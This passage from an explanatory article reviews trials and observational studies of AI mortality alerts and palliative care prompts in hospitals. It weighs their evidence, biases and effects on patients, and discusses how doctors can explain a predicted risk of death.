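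The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). If nearly all of the overall difference came from this tenth of the patients, their risk of death fell by roughly 7 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 14 patients flagged, which would be a remarkably large effect for a text message.

The relative reduction in cardiac deaths was even larger, but it is much less certain. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the other group. The hazard ratio was 0.07, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.56. If each group had about 800 such patients, these percentages represent about 2 deaths and 19 deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths by chance could have changed the result a lot. Cardiac deaths also account for only about 2 of the 7 percentage points between the groups'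 overall death rates, which suggests that most of the deaths the alerts prevented had other causes.

### What did the doctors do differently?

Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* that the researchers asked doctors to take the model's alerts seriously but let them choose how to treat the flagged patients. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than similar patients in the other group. Lin said that patients without obvious signs of illness gained most, because doctors would have given the others intensive care anyway.

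Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit might come less from the predictions than from the extra time and tests that flagged patients received. The trial can't separate these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge in their published report that they don't fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths.

Because the researchers randomised patients rather than doctors, the same doctor could treat people in both groups. A doctor who spends an extra hour with one patient because of an alert has less time for the others. In the most extreme case, which is unlikely, both groups would have had a death rate of about 3.95% without the trial, and the alerts would only have shifted attention to one group and deaths to the other. Doctors may also have learned from the alerts to look more carefully at everyone, which would make the benefit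 look smaller than it was. A trial that randomises whole wards or hospitals avoids most of this uncertainty.

Thirteen of the trial's authors, including both who analysed the data, could profit from the model's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. This is a reason to want an independent trial, although deaths are hard to misrecord. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, judged the trial to be at low risk of bias. They searched for studies up to May 2026, and their review includes no repeat of the trial. Outside researchers can't easily test the same model because its developers have not released the trained version. Lin told Merschel that 14 military hospitals were already using the model.

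### Fewer deaths in 11 American hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index is a machine-learning score built into Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes, it estimates a patient's risk of serious decline from their vital signs, blood tests, nursing assessments and age. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied its introduction at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI*. When a patient's score reached the highest-risk category, an alert went to the rapid response team, made up of critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) gives the threshold as a score above 60.

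Among 23,132 high-risk patients, 23.1% died in hospital before the system was in place and 18.6% afterwards, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

This before-and-after comparison can't show how many of the later patients would have died without the alerts. Between the two periods, a hospital might hire more nurses, improve its treatment of infections or admit healthier patients. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that such events may strongly confound this kind of study.

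The published figures suggest that the earlier and later patients differed in risk. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell from 0.300 to 0.229, or by 24%. After adjusting for differences in patients' risk, the researchers estimated the fall at 18%. Recorded differences between the two groups therefore seem to explain about a quarter of the improvement, and unrecorded differences could explain more.

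The group of "high-risk patients" can also change even if nobody's treatment does. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score above 60 and 231 of them die. After the hospital introduces alerts, nurses check vital signs more often and find that another 242 patients' scores briefly rise above 60. All 242 survive. The death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although the same 231 people die. A hospital can guard against this by also counting deaths among all its patients.

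The size of the benefit is another reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while response teams visited about 12 more of every 100. If only these extra visits saved lives, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner, and the hospitals trained their staff at the same time. The researchers credit the program as a whole, and Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

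An earlier study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), used a stronger design. It covers 9,938 patients at one hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are about equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The alerts were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

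The number of rapid response calls is much harder to interpret than the number of deaths, because a call can mean either that a patient got worse or that staff acted in time. The earlier study counted fewer calls as a success, while at RWJBarnabas more calls were a sign that the system was working.

### Other studies without random assignment

Several other hospitals have reported improvements after introducing alerts. Unexpected deaths fell by 26% on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, according to the University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients at Risk* reports a 25% fall in cardiac arrests and other major events, but it compared only the three months before and after the system started. Seasonal illness alone can change the rates of these events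 over such short periods.

The evidence is better when hospitals introduce alerts at different times, because hospitals with alerts can be compared with hospitals that don't have them yet. Taj and colleagues describe a 2020 study of this kind in 19 American hospitals, where specially trained nurses reviewed the scores remotely and contacted response teams. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with the system. Changes that affected all the hospitals at once can't explain this result, but the hospitals that started first may have been better run.

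Studies that compare patients whose alerts led to action with patients whose alerts didn't are much less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison in 2,906 ward patients. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours of an alert, and 1.06% of these patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others. After adjustment, in-hospital deaths were also about a third lower in the group that staff reassessed or treated.

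Staff may have chosen to respond to the patients they thought they could help. There may also be immortal time bias, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, could have been counted as someone whose alert led to no action. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second. If staff would have reassessed eight of those 31 patients later the same day had their hearts not stopped first, counting those eight in the first group instead would make the two rates roughly equal.

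The same problem affects a well-known study of TREWS, an American sepsis alert. After adjustment, patients were 18.7% less likely to die if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. Taj and colleagues rated this study at serious risk of bias because prompt confirmation may depend on how ill a patient is, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty.

A better test of cardiac arrest alerts may be coming. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial at several Korean hospitals, in which every site eventually gets the alerts, starting in random order.

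### What other randomised trials found

The table compares the Taiwanese mortality trial with two others published in 2025.

| What the alert was based on | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from an ECG | 15,965 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 90 days |
| Signs of a weak heart on an ECG | 13,631 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 30 days |
| Nurses' records (CONCERN) | About 60,000 | 0.55% | 0.95% | Hospital stay |

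The weak-heart trial took place at an academic hospital in Taiwan and involved some of the same researchers as the mortality trial. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors who received alerts found this condition in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% for doctors who didn't. The alerted doctors didn't order more ultrasound scans, but among flagged patients who had one, the scan found the condition in 34.2% with alerts and 20.2% without.

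The hazard ratio for death was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17), because the alerts led to only about 28 additional diagnoses among more than 6,800 patients. Even if 10% of those 28 patients would have died within 30 days and treatment saved half of them, the alerts would have prevented only one or two deaths out of about 300. Treating the weak hearts that the alerts found could still prevent deaths later. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the main outcome in the trial's registration after collecting the data.

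CONCERN is an early warning system that uses machine learning to analyse what nurses record about their patients. Its developers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that it prevented one death for every 250 patients and reports that it also shortened hospital stays. The death rate fell by about 42%, which is surprisingly large. With only 74 units, chance differences between them could have contributed, so this result also needs repeating.

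Older trials were less encouraging. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning systems, describes a 2013 trial of 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would need intensive care or die, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager did not change either outcome. A Cochrane review found no consistent benefit for patients from combining early warning scores with rapid response teams, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

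Trials of AI in heart care show a similar pattern. Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 of them in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* and found that AI improved how hospitals worked more often than it improved patients' outcomes. Reductions in deaths were less common, and were often small or significant mainly in subgroups.

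Economic studies sometimes have to assume a benefit that trials have not yet shown. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, for example, assumes that an AI alert in intensive care cuts the death rate by 15% among patients it correctly identifies as in danger. The figure comes from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring, because direct evidence about AI alerts was limited. Hospital managers who read that such a system is good value should check whether its effect on deaths was measured or assumed.

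### When can an alert save a life?

An alert can prevent a death only if staff didn't already know about the danger, someone responds in time and the response works. As a rough calculation,

deaths prevented = N × u × a × e

Alerts prevent N × u × a × e deaths, where N is the number of patients the model flags, u is the share whose danger staff had missed, a is the share of those whom staff reach in time, and e is how much the response lowers their average risk of death. If a model flags 100 patients, staff had missed the danger in 40% of them, they reach 75% of those in time, and treatment lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, the alerts prevent 100 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 3 deaths. If staff are so busy that they reach only 25% in time, the alerts prevent one. A model with a higher AUC can flag more of the right patients, but its alerts won't prevent deaths if there is no effective treatment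 or no doctor available to give it.

Many patients at high risk are obviously ill, so staff learn little from an alert about them. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of about two million hospital encounters in Denmark that compared a machine-learning model with NEWS, a score nurses can calculate from vital signs. Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 than NEWS did. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000. But a score that high should already alarm staff, so the model seems to add most for the patients least likely to be overlooked.

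An alert can also help by passing on what one member of staff already knows. A nurse may have been worried about a patient for hours before a doctor finds out. Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, says the system makes "nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team", according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

The effect of an alert depends as much on how staff respond as on what it says. Taj and colleagues report that in a study of COMPOSER, another American sepsis alert, patients got antibiotics sooner only when nurses acknowledged the alert and said they would notify a doctor immediately. Sending an alert to someone who can't treat the patient, like the nurse manager in the 2013 trial, adds a step. Hospitals can also run out of response teams and intensive care beds. At RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk stays with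 a rapid response call rose by almost half, and a smaller team might not have been able to handle the extra calls. Liu, a physician reviewing the CONCERN trial, suggests that hospitals increase intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

Finally, staff need something effective to do when they arrive. After a heart attack alert, for example, doctors can open the blocked artery. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe a Taiwanese trial in which an AI alert cut the typical time from arrival in the emergency department to this procedure from 96 minutes to 82. Staff get much less direction from a general warning of death. In the group without alerts in the Taiwanese mortality trial, patients with high-risk ECGs were more likely to die of sepsis and of cancer. Doctors can often treat sepsis if they find it early, but an extra examination on the ward will rarely help to cure cancer.

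### A policy can work even if the model knows nothing about causes

The Taiwanese researchers randomly assigned the alerts, so their trial estimates the effect of a policy. If Y is 1 for a patient who dies within 90 days and 0 for one who survives, that effect is

average of Y with the alert policy − average of Y without it = 3.6% − 4.3% = −0.7 points

The researchers did not randomly assign the shape of anyone's ECG, so the trial provides no evidence that a feature of the ECG causes death or that changing it would help. They didn't randomly assign intensive care either. Doctors who received an alert may also have ordered tests, changed drugs or visited more often, and any of these could have saved lives. The trial therefore doesn't show that every patient with a high-risk ECG should go to intensive care.

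As with the photographs of faces, an alert can help even if the model's inputs don't cause deaths. Suppose nurses write more notes about patients who worry them, so CONCERN predicts a higher risk of death for patients with many notes. An alert based on those notes could still bring a doctor to a patient with internal bleeding.

A successful trial also doesn't show that the patients with the highest scores gain the most. The result depends on the alert threshold, the staff and the treatments at the hospitals in the trial. It may not hold for AIRE, which is a different model, or at a hospital with no spare beds.

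To test Khera's suggestion that closer attention explains the benefit, researchers could compare alerts from an AI model with alerts from a simple score, sent to the same staff in the same way. A Thai trial of 574 emergency patients with sepsis made a similar comparison. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with a conventional rule-based alert. The model therefore seems to have helped beyond the effect of the reminder itself.

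Testing whether AI alerts prevent more deaths than simpler alerts would be much harder. If 3.6% of patients died with AI alerts and 4.0% with simpler ones, a trial would need more than 70,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

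## Does predicting death improve care near the end of life?

Prompts based on a patient's predicted risk of death can lead doctors to hold more conversations about serious illness. They can also increase referrals to palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports patients and families, often alongside treatment for the disease. In two trials of such prompts, fewer people had chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks of life. Researchers have much less evidence on whether patients felt better or got the care they wanted, and the results so far show no clear improvement.

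### Why the risk doesn't have to fall

Suppose a man with advanced cancer has a 40% risk of dying within six months, and no available treatment would change that risk. His doctor can still ask what matters most to him and which treatments he would refuse. If he spends his last weeks at home because of that conversation, it was worth having even though it did not change his risk.

Let p be his chance of dying within six months, V the improvement in his care if he does die in that time, and C the distress and time that the conversation costs. If it brings no benefit to people who live longer, it is worth having when

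p × V > C

If V is ten times C, the conversation is worthwhile at any risk of death above 10%. Many conversations also help people who live for years, which lowers the threshold.

As with hip replacement, an ordinary mortality model can estimate the risk, because a conversation is unlikely to change survival much. But V is a treatment effect on the patient's care rather than on survival, so a hospital still needs trials to find out whether the conversations help.

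### Prompts to cancer clinicians in Pennsylvania

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports an early trial at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics in 2019. A machine-learning model used health records to predict each patient's risk of death within 180 days. The clinics were randomly ordered, and their 78 clinicians, who cared for 14,607 patients, began receiving prompts when their clinic's turn came.

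Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many serious illness conversations they had recently had and how that compared with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risks of death, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out.

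Clinicians documented a conversation at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the prompts and at 15.2% afterwards. The rate also rose by nearly 2 percentage points among patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had started to think about prognosis more often.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that the increase lasted. Conversations took place at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients when prompts were used, compared with 3.4% without them. They also examined the care of patients who died.

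| Among patients who died | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Documented serious illness conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Doctors generally regard less chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life as an improvement, because the drugs have side effects and little time to help. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. The odds of late treatment fell by 30% in the raw figures and by 75% in the adjusted analysis. Only 24 patients in the group without prompts had late treatment, so a few cases could change either estimate a lot. Among patients the model had classed as high risk, the fall was not significant.

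Even with prompts, more than two thirds of the patients who died had no documented conversation. A later trial at the same health system, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), suggests that stronger prompting adds little. It included 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 10%. With text reminders alone, 11.2% had a documented conversation within six months. The figure was 14.1% when clinicians also saw how they compared with colleagues and patients received a short questionnaire about their wishes. Neither addition helped on its own, and the combination didn't significantly change palliative care referrals or aggressive treatment near death.

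### Prompts in other settings

*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 70 doctors at an American teaching hospital. Half of them received an email and a pager message when a model predicted a high risk of death for one of their patients. The messages recommended a conversation about future care and a note in the patient's record.

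Doctors who got the messages documented a conversation with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for the other doctors. But when the researchers counted notes by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, and the difference was not significant. Some of the alerted doctors may have written notes that a colleague would otherwise have written. The trial had only 314 patients, so it can't rule out a worthwhile increase in the share of patients who had a conversation.

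The Be-A-PAL trial tested default referral to palliative care (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*). It randomised 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. An algorithm scored each patient's need for palliative care using criteria from national guidelines. In seven of the clinics, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit unless the cancer clinician objected within 48 hours.

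Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at these clinics had a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% at the others. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 (6.5%) at these clinics had cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) at the others. This difference had borderline statistical significance.

Prompting doctors effectively is harder in primary care, where most patients are not close to death. A pilot trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota started with 127,080 patients. Each week, palliative care specialists reviewed the records of the 40 patients whom a model ranked as having the greatest need. Over about ten months, they reviewed 934 patients and at least once judged 230 of them suitable for a consultation. In practices assigned to receive prompts, the specialists messaged the doctors of 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72 of these patients, and 37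 had one before the trial ended.

In the trial, it took 61 days with the prompts and 72 without for one in every 1,000 patients to have a consultation. The researchers put the probability that the prompts shortened the wait at 88%. The prompts had a clearer effect on how soon doctors ordered consultations. The most common reason doctors gave for not referring a patient was that the patient wasn't interested.

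### What did patients and families experience?

A note in a record shows that a doctor did something, but the patient may not have benefited. Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' quality of life or distress. The Be-A-PAL researchers did, and after 24 weeks they found no significant difference between clinics with and without default referral in quality of life or in how much patients felt heard and understood. On the 56-point quality-of-life scale, the average change differed by half a point, in favour of the clinics without it.

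That finding is weak evidence of no benefit. Only 78 people answered the final survey, and about half of those who had answered the first survey did not answer the final one. The survey also compared people who had received palliative care at the default-referral clinics with a random sample from the other clinics, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Patients who had palliative care typically had about three visits, while people in some earlier trials that improved quality of life had up to six.

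A 2026 review by Hou and colleagues combined seven American randomised trials covering 125,666 patients. The trials used health records to identify people for palliative care, often by diagnosis, symptoms or time in intensive care, so they only partly test mortality models. According to *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, patients in the alert groups were 2.67 times as likely to have a palliative care consultation and 1.22 times as likely to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart the heart.

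The review found no significant effect on families' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, or on whether care matched patients' goals. The evidence on each of these outcomes came from two trials with 262 participants in total. The evidence on consultations came from 26,701 participants, so researchers know much more about the effect of prompts on referrals than about their effect on patients.

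In two trials, patients in the alert groups were 13% more likely to die in hospital (p = 0.05). The review attributes this to staff recognising dying patients earlier and giving more of them comfort-focused care. This is plausible, but deaths in hospital are a poor measure of harm because they depend on where people die as well as when. Another American health system introduced an AI alert, and its doctors held goals-of-care discussions in 6.7% of patient encounters in 2024, up from 1.2% in 2021. *Improving End-of-Life Care Through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* reports that the ratio of actual to expected deaths fell by 32% over the same period. A hospital can lower that ratio by discharging more dying patients to hospice, even if no one lives longer. Counting all deaths within a fixed period, such as 90 days, avoids this problem.

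Research on new models is unlikely to fill these gaps soon. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies. Of these, 42% aimed mainly to predict death or survival, and only 17% tested a tool in practice. Another 2026 review, *The Technologies, Applicability, and Trade-Offs of AI in Palliative Care*, concludes that researchers have done little to explore how AI could support care that fits patients' values.

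### Do better predictions change doctors' decisions?

The Pennsylvania prompts combined a prediction with reminders and peer comparisons, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions without reminders or peer comparisons. In the study, 51 cancer doctors read about three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each would live, and decided whether to recommend advance care planning or palliative care. The doctors then saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI model and answered again.

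The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from an adapted version of an established prognostic index. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8% after the doctors saw the predictions. It was 82.3% when the prediction gave a range in months, but 56.8% when it only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients.

This was an easy test for the model because each range was centred on the "correct" answer. For a patient expected to live 21 months, for example, the prediction was 18 to 24 months. The doctors only had to believe the predictions, but a real model's predictions would sometimes mislead them.

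After seeing the predictions, doctors changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about advance care planning and 0.7% of those about palliative care. The table gives their original recommendations.

| Expected survival | Recommended advance care planning | Recommended palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| 35 months | 64.7% | 43.1% |
| 21 months | 82.4% | 72.5% |
| 4.5 months | 98.0% | 94.1% |

This isn't very surprising, because nearly all the doctors already recommended advance care planning and palliative care for the patient with the shortest expected survival. For the patient expected to live about three years, an accurate prediction gave them no new reason to act. Guidelines recommend both services for all three patients, so the doctors who said no needed a different view of when to offer them rather than a better prognosis.

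On paper, the doctors also recommended planning much more often than clinicians in Pennsylvania documented conversations with real patients. The two measures differ, but doctors probably often agree that a conversation is a good idea and then don't have it. A reminder on the morning of the appointment addresses that problem directly.

Other studies also suggest that how a hospital responds to a prediction matters more than the prediction itself. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* describes alerts at a Missouri health system for patients with high predicted mortality. The alerts did not increase palliative care consultations or do-not-resuscitate orders. The model also ranked patients much less accurately than it had in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months. By contrast, automatic consultation orders for hospital patients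 with lung disease, dementia or kidney failure nearly tripled consultation rates in a trial reported in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024). Those orders were based on diagnosis and used no mortality model.

As with hospital alerts, researchers could find out how much a model adds by comparing it with a simple rule, such as reminding doctors about everyone with stage IV cancer.

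### Is risk of death a good stand-in for need?

Palliative care specialists object that the patients most likely to die are not always those who most need help. A list ranked by risk puts a woman with a 50% risk of death within a year ahead of a man with a 5% risk, even if she is comfortable and has told her family exactly what she wants, while he is in severe pain and has discussed his wishes with nobody.

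*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* tested this at four primary care practices in Boston. Twenty doctors assessed their own patients, most of them chronically ill, without knowing which ones a machine-learning tool had classed as at high risk of dying within a year. The table covers the 284 patients who were still alive and known to the doctors.

| Doctor's view | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
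| Needs a serious illness conversation | 123 | 56 |
| Doesn't need one now | 22 | 83 |

Doctors agreed that a conversation was needed for 85% of the patients the tool flagged (123 of 145). They described 14 of the other 22 as stable or fairly robust. The tool flagged 69% of the patients who doctors thought needed a conversation (123 of 179), but this figure is inflated because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients.

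Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 such patients are high risk. At the rates in the table, 85 of them and about 363 of the 900 low-risk patients would need a conversation. The tool would flag only 85 of the 448 patients who need one, or 19%. A high predicted risk is therefore a good reason to start a conversation, but a low predicted risk doesn't justify skipping it.

Predicted risk was a much weaker guide to who needed more specialised care. Among the 123 patients whom the tool flagged and whose doctors wanted a conversation, the doctors thought 28% needed a palliative care specialist and 14% needed a discussion about hospice. Patients might have disagreed. Only 20 of the 66 doctors invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in palliative care.

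Developers still have a practical reason to predict death, because hospitals record deaths much more reliably than needs. A model trained instead on past palliative referrals would learn whom doctors used to refer, and could overlook the same people they did. Prompts based on risk of death may even help those people. In Pennsylvania, conversations increased more among patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, from 0.9% to 5.2% of appointments.

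Hospitals can also combine prognosis with symptoms to decide which patients to refer to palliative care, although this may not lead to more referrals. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (2026) compared 190 cancer patients before a hospital introduced such a tool with 190 afterwards. About a fifth were referred in both periods, but patients with breast or prostate cancer were referred earlier after the change.

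Staff can check the algorithm's list of flagged patients before anyone contacts them. *Building a presence*, a study of six American health systems, found that algorithms flagged many people who were unsuitable for palliative care or who declined it. Such errors matter less when a flag prompts a conversation than when it prompts a specialist consultation, because a conversation is a way to find out what someone needs.

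### When a prompt to talk becomes pressure to stop treatment

Doctors may also feel that a prompt tells them what to decide. PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care* makes this criticism of a trial in 17 American intensive care units. Its 3,250 patients had a serious long-term illness and had been on a ventilator for at least two days. Depending on the unit, a pop-up message asked doctors to estimate the patient's prognosis, to say whether they had offered comfort-focused care, or both. Doctors who had not offered it had to explain why.

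PulmCCM reasonably objects that the pop-ups kept returning until doctors answered, that many of the patients were not especially old, and that hospital companies have a financial interest in shorter stays. Asking whether a doctor has offered comfort care suggests the expected answer, unlike asking whether the doctor knows the patient's wishes.

In units with both questions, 8.9% of patients went on to hospice, compared with 7.3% in units with neither, and doctors ordered comfort care about a day earlier. The prognosis question alone had no effect. Death rates after 30, 90 and 180 days did not differ, which is some reassurance that the messages didn't shorten lives. But these results don't show whether the patients who received comfort care sooner wanted it.

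The usual measures of success can hide this kind of harm. A lower rate of chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life looks like an improvement, but researchers calculate that rate only among people who died. Suppose a clinic gives chemotherapy to 100 very ill patients. Ten die within two weeks and 90 live longer, some of them because of the drugs. If the clinic gave none of them chemotherapy, its rate of late chemotherapy would fall to zero, even if more patients died.

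Trials also need to report survival. In Be-A-PAL, 31.1% of patients at the default-referral clinics died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7% at the other clinics. This result is encouraging, but the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

Many patients want both frank information and more treatment. Of the 1,166 people who answered the questionnaire in the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 88.3% wanted to know "all the details" and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. For many of them, a good conversation might end with a decision to continue treatment, which a hospital would count as a failure if it judged conversations by how much treatment they prevent.

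If doctors avoid discussing end-of-life care, they may continue treatment that a patient would have refused. Patients can also decline the care that a prompt leads them to be offered. In Be-A-PAL, 99 of the 265 people whose clinicians had not objected to a referral declined a palliative care visit. Patients on ventilators usually can't speak, so it is harder for them to resist pressure. A high predicted risk alone doesn't justify withdrawing their treatment.

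A fairer test of these prompts would record patients' wishes, then count how often patients were treated against those wishes and how often they didn't get treatment they wanted and could have benefited from.

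## What should patients be told about their own predicted risk of death?

A patient who hears that she has a high risk of death will often ask, "What can I do about it?" An ordinary mortality model doesn't estimate how her risk would change if she or her doctor did something differently, but her doctor can explain what the figure means and what trials have found about lowering the risk. Before sharing the figure, the doctor should find out whether she wants to hear it.

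### "What can I do about it?"

For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 neurosurgeons, 14 caregivers and 13 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, about a model that predicts survival. One patient had little interest in a life expectancy figure but wanted to know whether exercise, diet or a different treatment could help.

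Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that this is a question about causes, which a list of the model's most important inputs can't answer. In their simulated example, insulin was the strongest predictor of kidney disease only because diabetes leads to both, and a patient who stopped taking insulin could die.

Patients may misread a change in their survival score as showing whether a drug is working. Mathur, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracts From PVRI 2026 Dublin*, showed an online dashboard of AI survival scores to 18 people, mostly patients with high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs and leaders of their support groups. The participants wanted to use it to see how changes in medication affected survival. But doctors often add a drug because a patient is getting worse, so the score may fall after the change even if the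 drug is helping.

A caregiver in the glioblastoma study said the family would not have chosen surgery if they had known how little time the patient had left. They had expected the operation to add about a year. A forecast of short survival after surgery could have corrected that expectation, but it wouldn't have shown how long he would have lived without the operation.

The doctor therefore has to answer the patient's question from other evidence, mainly trials of specific treatments. Sometimes the answer is that no known treatment would lower the risk much. The doctor can then talk about what would make the patient's remaining time better.

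### An honest explanation of a 12% risk

Suppose the 74-year-old woman with a narrowed aortic valve has asked to hear her predicted risk. Her doctor might say:

> "A computer program compared your records with those of past patients. Out of every 100 people with records like yours, about 12 died within a year and 88 were still alive. The program can't predict which group you will be in. The real number could easily be 9 or 15, and it could be further off if our patients differ from the ones the program was built on. About three quarters of the people with records like yours had a new valve, so 12 in 100 isn't your risk either with or without the operation. Trials have found that a new valve helps many people with severe narrowing live longer, and I'd like to go through how well those results apply to you. The program also gave you a higher figure because a protein in your blood is low. We'll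 look for the reason, but we don't know that raising the protein itself would help you live longer."

The range of 9 to 15 assumes the estimate comes from 400 similar patients, which gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 3 percentage points. This margin covers only chance variation, so the doctor also needs to know how well the model is calibrated at the woman's hospital.

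The doctor mentions both the 12 deaths and the 88 survivors because either number alone could make the outlook seem worse or better than it is. The doctor also leaves out the model's accuracy, because patients could easily misunderstand it. Parsons and colleagues told their participants that the glioblastoma model was 90% accurate for life expectancy, which a patient could take to mean that a forecast of one year has a 90% chance of being right.

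*Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* (Post, Badea and colleagues, 2022) recommends presenting a prediction as a probability, with its uncertainty. It suggests explaining a 50% one-year survival rate by saying that, in the past, half of people with the diagnosis were alive after a year.

Predictions of survival time need particular care. One patient in the glioblastoma study worried about a doctor announcing that an algorithm had predicted 5.6 years. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026), a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, favours a range, or a description of the best, worst and most likely cases. Suppose half of similar patients live for at least 12 months and the risk of death is the same every month. About 10% will die within two months, and another 10% will live more than three years. A patient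 who hears only "12 months" won't expect either outcome.

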